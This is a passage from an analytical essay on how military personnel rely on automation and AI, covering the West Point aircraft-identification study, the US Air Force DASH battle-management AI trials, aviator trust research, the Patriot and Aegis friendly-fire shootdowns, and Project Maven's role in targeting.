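The experiment did not test whether training helps cadets evaluate and appreciate AI better. All the cadets had received West Point's training and none of the public had, so any other difference between the groups could explain the result. Defense One, a news site on military affairs, nonetheless reported the study under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

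The cadets differed from the public comparison group in several such ways. West Point selects its students, who have chosen a military career. They attend an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were male, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. Cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering. They volunteered through a compulsory course in international relations, for a very small amount of course credit. Of the 529 students invited, 45 per cent took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject or more conscientious than their classmates.

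The public took the survey three years before the cadets, when tools such as ChatGPT were not yet part of everyday life. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to greater exposure since 2022. People of the same age outside the army might also have become more careful through that exposure.

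The cadets' greater skill at the task is perhaps the most plausible alternative explanation. Someone who can identify an aircraft has less reason to accept a wrong label, with or without lessons about AI. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time would get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The estimated effect of being a cadet therefore probably still includes some of the difference in skill.

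The same model also provides little evidence that AI education was the cause. After controlling for group, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Still, if knowledge of AI protected the cadets, one would expect some sign of this among the people who knew the most about AI.

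A better test would randomly assign cadets to take the training sooner or later and give both groups the aircraft task in between. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thinks the result shows training could work. The study doesn't cover sergeants or experienced officers, and the researchers recommend testing both.

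The task left out much of what makes real supervision difficult. It took a median of 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure omission errors. Good performance over ten rounds also does not rule out carelessness after months of work with a machine that is nearly always right, which is when operators seem most likely to stop checking.

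### Other experiments with a military setting

Longer exposure is rare in this research, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would cause four million deaths and sacrificing all the soldiers would cause six million, with three compromises in between.

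The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human, so the two advisers were about equally influential. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start.

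This is evidence of influence, not over-reliance, because the cadets had no correct answer to abandon. Some may also have changed their choice because the researchers kept asking, and the study had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Several cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group with a robot adviser changed their choices as often as the group with a human one. What people say about trusting machines may therefore be a poor guide to how much machines influence them.

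People can also use a machine sensibly and gain little from it. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Their use of the software was reasonably well calibrated and did not change when they were tired, but the software did not improve their detection when they were alert. Fatigue also made them more confident in their false alarms. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study relied on their own confidence when deciding whether to resist the robot, so a tired operator may hold on to wrong answers.

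The largest experiments with military personnel point towards algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It reports strong evidence of aversion, contrary to "widespread fears of automation bias", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

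These participants resemble real users much more than online volunteers do, and the replica is more realistic than pictures of aircraft. The result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software proposes. It also fits with how reluctant Holbrook and colleagues' participants were to reverse an identification of civilians. But people in an experiment have time to be careful and know that researchers are watching, whereas an analyst on a long shift may face a queue of targets and a commander who wants them approved.

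The meaning of the result also depends on why personnel rejected the recommendations. Someone may accept that the software identified the target correctly but refuse the strike because it would kill too many civilians. Their refusal shows aversion to the algorithm only if they would accept the same strike when a human analyst recommended it. If they would reject it whoever recommended it, they are making a judgement that the machine could not make.

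## Planning trials, simulators and surveys with military personnel

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military staffs plan with and without AI. In each trial, companies and military programmers have about two weeks to build software for a simulated war, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from consoles, try it out. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each 2025 trial dealt with one small part of that work.

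### Faster decisions in DASH-1

The first trial, in Las Vegas in April 2025, tested tools that help battle managers decide which actions on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable, such as attacking a target, rescuing someone or resupplying a unit. Four companies and a military coding team built the tools for American and Canadian battle managers, who went through one scenario without them and then a similar one with them.

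Henley (2025), writing for an Air Force public affairs office, gives the official results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The teams' average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project at the time, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

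Because the run without tools came first, practice may account for some of the seven-fold improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. More importantly, Cannon compared the machines' errors with people's errors but gave no figure for the errors of the two together. His results therefore don't show whether battle managers corrected the machines' mistakes or passed them on.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems humans could address. Cannon had said that the software responded to these problems. If he was right, people may have given little thought to some of the extra responses.

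### Fast plans and unworkable ones in DASH-2

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon or other system against an identified target. The best choice is often a combination. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he might need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. Six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the options.

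Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that human staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software was about 400 times faster.

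| What is compared | Calculation | Software's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce one set of plans | 960 seconds ÷ 8 seconds | 120 times |
| Plans written per second | (10 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 960) | 400 times |
| Ohlund's figure for speed | Ohlund did not explain it | 16 times |

The 400-fold figure is higher than the 120-fold one because it also counts the extra plans. Ohlund's sixteen-fold figure does not match General Claude's, since it would cut 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds. Ohlund may have averaged fast tools with slow ones, or included time people spent on the task.

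These figures don't measure how quickly a decision is made. Suppose a battle manager spends three minutes reviewing plans that the software wrote in eight seconds. The whole job takes 188 seconds instead of 960, about five times faster. Software that wrote the plans in one second would save only seven more seconds. Once plans take only seconds to write, the review takes up nearly all the time, so a commander who wants more speed has to shorten it.

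Officials also described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). General Claude told reporters the following month that some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can block the heat that such sensors detect.

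Software can match people and still make many mistakes if people make many too, and the Department of War gave no error rate for the human teams. The software also writes more plans, so it would produce more bad ones even at the same error rate.

The mistake in General Claude's example is also hard to catch, because the weapon exists, the target is real and the plan would work on a clear day. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and expected later versions to take such factors into account. Until then, he said, a human would have to make sure the plans were viable.

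One vendor's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, so roughly two thirds of its invalid recommendations must have had the same cause. A battle manager who discovered that cause could reject every affected plan at once. But if all the plans contained the same mistake, comparing them would not reveal it.

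### Six thousand options in an hour

Two of the vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in one hour. A person who tried to review them all as they appeared would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. (Ohlund gave the 70 per cent figure for one vendor without saying whether it was one of these two.)

Each problem has 300 options, 90 of them invalid, and the reviewer has three minutes to choose. A reviewer who needed 30 seconds to check an option properly could check only six in that time. Checking all 6,000 options across all the problems would take 50 hours.

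People therefore see a selection ranked by the machine. In DASH-2, the software ranked its options by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the changing situation, and battle managers chose from the list. The number of valid options near the top is what matters to them. The table assumes that the top five are no better or worse than the rest, and that mistakes are independent.

| Share of options that are valid | Invalid options in 6,000 | Invalid options in the 300 for one problem | Chance that the top five include an invalid one |
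|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 | 83% |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 41% |
| 97% | 180 | 9 | 14% |

A battle manager who always took the first option from a tool that was right 70 per cent of the time would choose about six invalid plans across the 20 problems. A manager who checked each first option and caught 80 per cent of the invalid ones would let through about one.

Ranking may help if the software can separate strong options from weak ones, but it may also make things worse. A tool that does not account for cloud when it proposes weapons probably will not account for it when it ranks them. Because the ranking would leave out this drawback, infrared weapons could appear near the top of the list in weather that makes them useless.

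A reviewer can find a flaw in the first option on a ranked list by examining it, but cannot easily tell that a better option is in fortieth place or that the software never considered it.

The lists were still useful to the people who worked with them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software therefore helps him most with those systems, where he is also least able to check its output.

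Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to begin with narrow uses of AI. His reason, given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, is that people can second-guess software when they still have a good sense of what its results should look like.

### The best tool against human planners in DASH-3

In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel wrote complete courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting forces. The problems ranged from ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike, to more obscure tasks, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools.

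In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to write courses of action, and evaluators considered 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

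- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- They also put people under stress, which does not affect software.
- Participants worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.
- Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot some of the details under pressure, but the best tools retained everything.
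- The company behind the best tool had prepared the material for it, by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance.

The last of these matters most outside the laboratory, because a staff at war may not have time to clean up its data before asking for a plan. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team.

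DASH-3 does not show whether developers had solved the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually, such as the closure of an airfield. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (outputs the AI had invented), but a plan without them can still fail if the software left something out.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software did each of the 13 steps with 97 per cent validity, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 67 per cent of the plans would be error-free. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

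Because people scored 48 per cent on their own plans, human reviewers may not recognise a bad plan from a machine, although finding a flaw is usually easier than writing a flawless plan. Reviewers can at least be strict. When a tool offers ten plans and most are valid, rejecting a good one by mistake does little harm, because there is probably another on the list.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them more. She described some of their outputs as "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is a sensible attitude if she then looked for what they were missing.

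### The 2026 trials and the missing measurement

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three earlier tasks in a trial called MASH, in which one tool's output became the next tool's input. Space Force personnel joined the battle managers. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and could now complete five or six in that time. His estimate covers people and software together, so it is closer to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1 than to the 400-fold figure. Some of the improvement may come from a week's practice.

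When tools are linked, mistakes in one also carry over to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody intervenes, the chance that all three are right is about 73 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the final plan may not realise that the first tool misjudged the target.

The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), and he reported only an early trend towards faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the trial, but gives no accuracy figures.

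None of these accounts of the 2025 and 2026 trials includes the share of bad plans operators caught. The Air Force may have the data, because its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH-2, and evaluators in DASH-3 judged which plans were valid. Comparing those judgements with the plans operators chose would give a first estimate.

MASH came closest to testing this. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* that operators had to stress-test the software's logic and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. The volume and quality of the plans they submitted rose in the second week. The software may have improved, the operators may have chosen better, or both. People whose job is to find faults will probably find more of them than people with a queue of taskings to clear.

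The Air Force could measure this directly by planting plans with known flaws among the good ones. It would need to record how many flawed plans and how many good plans operators rejected, and how both numbers changed as the pace rose.

### Trust and behaviour in a flight simulator

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recorded what 17 Army aviators did with automation and compared it with how much they said they trusted it. The aviators had an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes in a computer simulation, where they had to monitor systems, answer radio calls, track a target and manage resources at the same time.

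The aviators could hand any of the jobs to automation whenever they liked. If their performance dropped too far, a prompt suggested that they do so. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they filled in another about this system.

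Neither score predicted how long an aviator left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. The task made more difference. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

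The workload effect fits the theory that busy crews rely on a machine more without having a higher opinion of it. But following a prompt to turn on automation is different from accepting a wrong answer, and the study did not measure how often the aviators noticed the automation's mistakes.

Aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. This looks like poor calibration, but Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. The aviators may have been right, since task scores were about one point higher for each extra 10 per cent of the time they used the automation, and a person with four tasks may do better with mediocre help than with none. However, the aviators decided when to use the automation, so it may not have caused the whole difference in scores.

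The automation did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would count against complacency. They also recorded eye movements, which could show where the aviators were looking, but did not analyse them for their report.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a real link between trust and use. With one questionnaire score per person, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The result is good evidence that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what aviators do, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that trust has no effect.

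### What officers and cadets say about trust

Most military surveys use only a questionnaire. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant rates several imaginary systems whose features vary at random. For example, one system might act alone and another under human supervision. If ratings are consistently higher when a feature is present, that feature probably raises trust.

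Lushenko describes the method in more detail in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which concerns officers' trust in working with machines on the battlefield. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios, giving more than 800 ratings. This is an efficient way to compare features, because each officer serves as their own comparison. But ratings from the same officer are not independent of each other, and Lushenko cautions that this convenience sample does not represent the American military.

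Lushenko (2023) notes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may support using a system without trusting it. An officer who doubts an AI tool's output may still approve its use because an enemy has one or because no better option is available.

Lushenko also surveyed cadets with Robert Sparrow, one of the philosophers who predicted "minotaur" teams. Their *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) addresses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment were more sceptical of AI than the public, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

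Those cadets also followed wrong advice less often, so attitudes sometimes match behaviour. Attitudes can also determine whether people use a machine at all. The War Zone describes a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Surveys are less informative about how people use a machine once it is running. Participants rate a system from a short description, with no queue of targets, no deadline and no machine errors to catch. Surveys also measure trust as a general opinion, which may not predict whether someone over-relies on a particular output. An officer who distrusts a planning tool may still accept its choice of an infrared weapon on a cloudy day because the screen doesn't show the cloud, while an officer who trusts the tool may check the forecast and reject the same plan.

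The officers at a war college are also more likely to approve such a tool than to spend a shift using it. If they approve one they distrust, they may expect their staff to check its plans carefully, but the staff may take the approval as proof that careful checking is unnecessary.

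## Accidents with the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

Crews of the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis systems have shot down aircraft that they mistook for attackers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system had reported incoming missiles. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's sensors had tracked it accurately. Only the Patriot crews clearly acted on a wrong machine output, and other failures had left them little information to check it against.

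### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, just after it began its descent, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder, and British and American witnesses.

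The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence for the classification, although it seemed to confirm it. If the Tornado had answered in the encrypted mode, the software would not have classified it as a missile. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

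The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

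The inquiry also found several failures that had nothing to do with trust:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the flight and found it working.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
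- Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire into account when they set the routes for returning aircraft.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes. Guo and colleagues judge reliance against what a rational person with the same information would have done, and by that standard the crew may not have over-relied on the software. There is a stronger case against the organisation, which told the crew to trust the software and sent them to war without the means to check it.

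### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White over central Iraq as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The agreement made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

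Agreement between similar systems can be much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each of two batteries wrongly reports a missile on one occasion in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one occasion in 10,000. If the same conditions always cause errors in both, both will be wrong on one occasion in 100, and the second report adds no evidence.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, and the laboratory examined the shootdowns for the Army. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give commanders a second look.

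According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor detected the F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

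The two accounts disagree about whether anyone deliberately ordered a launch, and about whether the radars misclassified White's aircraft as a missile or displayed a false track with no real object behind it. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile. The false track Hawley describes would explain it, but he published his account 14 years later and clearly sympathises with the crews.

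If Hawley is right, the safeguard of requiring a person to act before the system could fire failed because the person who acted did not realise that he was making the decision to fire. More scepticism about the missile track or a clear reminder of which mode the launchers were in might have stopped him.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions the Army had made over two decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could take over most of the battle because almost anything it detected there would be an attacker, and the risk of a mistake mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where tracks are much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

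Early studies, including Hawley's own, suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on automatic operation more than its record justified.

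The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Instructors concentrated on drills that quickly qualified soldiers for a crew, instead of teaching them to judge ambiguous tracks. The general in charge of air-defence training described the difficulty of the job to Hawley as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

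These three causes reinforced each other. Automatic operation gave crews little practice making decisions, short training left them knowing too little to question the system, and a culture of trust made both seem acceptable. Because the system had worked in 1991, the Army had little reason to look for the problem.

Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. This is good evidence that his explanation does not depend on hindsight, which often makes accidents look more predictable than they were. But he says that although his field is good at foreseeing the kinds of errors people will make, it is very weak at foreseeing how often and when they will occur.

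### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was protecting, and crews engaged all nine. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

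The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three broad shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to the war, because operation was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

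It considered largely automatic operation necessary against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been false. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one warning in 200 would be false. A crew that could reasonably trust the warnings in the second case would be badly wrong to trust them as much in Iraq.

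The board also included an incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, an F-16 pilot received an alert that a radar was targeting him and assumed it was the enemy's. The alert did not show whose radar it was, so he misinterpreted the machine's output rather than accepting an incorrect output.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 and fired two missiles at it when it was about nine miles away. All 290 people on board died. The flight had lasted about seven minutes, and the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

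Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the official investigation supports only the part about climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the sensor data were accurate in his endorsement, published in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But he wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14.

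The table compares the recorded data with the crew's beliefs. The speeds come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the crew fired | Descending in the last half minute |
| Speed | Slow | As fast as a fighter |
| IFF | A Mode III signal from the airliner, and at least one Mode II signal, possibly from another aircraft | The airliner had sent both signals |
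| Type of aircraft | Aegis did not determine this | F-14 |

The misidentification began with the IFF signals. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, while Mode II is military, and American intelligence had linked a particular Mode II code to Iranian F-14s. An operator had set his equipment to pick up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so he probably received a signal from another aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says this aircraft was still on the ground.

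The officer coordinating the ship's air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft could send both signals, so the airliner's Mode III signal did not reassure him. He sensibly sought independent evidence by having a sailor check the airline timetable. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was late.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The crew passed correct altitudes to Rogers until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A sailor then began reporting that it was descending, some 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Three others supported him, but it is unclear whether they had concluded this independently. Correct altitude data had not been enough to make the trend obvious, and Crowe recommended examining a way to show on the ship's large display whether a contact was ascending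 or descending.

Crowe doubted that avoiding these errors in reading Aegis would have saved the airliner. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings. He also thought that one altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive, though it might have confirmed a decision that Rogers was already forming. This is an admiral's judgement about a naval crew, and nobody can test it.

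Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as harm from a bias against automation. The evidence for that is thin, because misreading a display is different from distrusting it, and Crowe's account does not mention anyone doubting Aegis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that Navy research pointed to the display's design and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend and were already in a gunfight. The case is best understood as a failure to interpret good data under pressure, and more trust in the machine would not necessarily have prevented it.

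### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis perform similar tasks and offer similar modes, so Kahn and colleagues compare them to find out what the organisations contributed. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred people to make the decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

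The Army encouraged its crews to trust Patriot, while a 1991 Navy training manual told sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty. The manual described their training as "a never-ending process" and made them responsible for the system's use. But it also told them to treat a contact as an enemy if they could not get the correct IFF reply and time was short. A Navy crew that followed this advice could have made the Patriot crew's mistake about the Tornado.

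The comparison does not show which approach is safer. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that case rather than the practice that led to it. The two services also faced different threats, in different places and 15 years apart. The change in the Army's own practice is better evidence that organisations influence how much operators rely on automation. The Army warned units against Patriot's automatic mode in 1984 but had made it the default by 2002.

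Navy practice has not prevented later mistakes either. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, and that both of the jet's crew members ejected safely. Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire, which is consistent with the cruiser's crew either trusting a wrong output or misreading a correct one.

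### The decisions nobody counted

The Tornado inquiry connected a power fault, missing codes, delayed equipment and a training policy to one decision that took about a minute. Accident inquiries do not examine decisions that went well in the same detail.

The figures for Patriot in Iraq in 2003 show what is missing.

| | The missile warning was right | The missile warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
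| **Patriot fired** | 9 ballistic missiles | 2 friendly aircraft |
| **Patriot did not fire** | None of the missiles that threatened defended areas | Unknown |

Firing was the right response in nine of 11 engagements, or 82 per cent. Measuring how well crews resisted false warnings would also require the number they dismissed, which is missing. The two false warnings they acted on would be half of the total if they had dismissed two others, but 1 per cent if they had dismissed 198.

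Patriot crews probably dismissed some false tracks on their own judgement. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report about operators who saw "spurious targets" on their screens and wondered whether they were real, so some crews evidently did question the system despite their training. Nobody seems to have published how many false tracks crews saw, how many they dismissed and how many disappeared before anyone had to decide.

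## AI in target selection in Somalia and Gaza

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would search the footage for people and vehicles, and analysts would review what it flagged. Google, the first technology company involved, said at the time that the flagging was meant to save lives and was only for non-offensive uses. Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book about the programme in 2026, disputes this in an interview on techyes. She found that many of the military operators hoped to reduce civilian harm, but that the military always intended the software to help select targets. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place.

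Flagging can affect who gets attacked even if the software never labels anyone a target, because it directs people's attention. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, gives an example from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He later said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

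The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the commander's mistake was to treat them as a threat, and no public evidence shows whether the alert caused that mistake. The case is therefore evidence that Maven influenced an attack, but not that anyone over-relied on it.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

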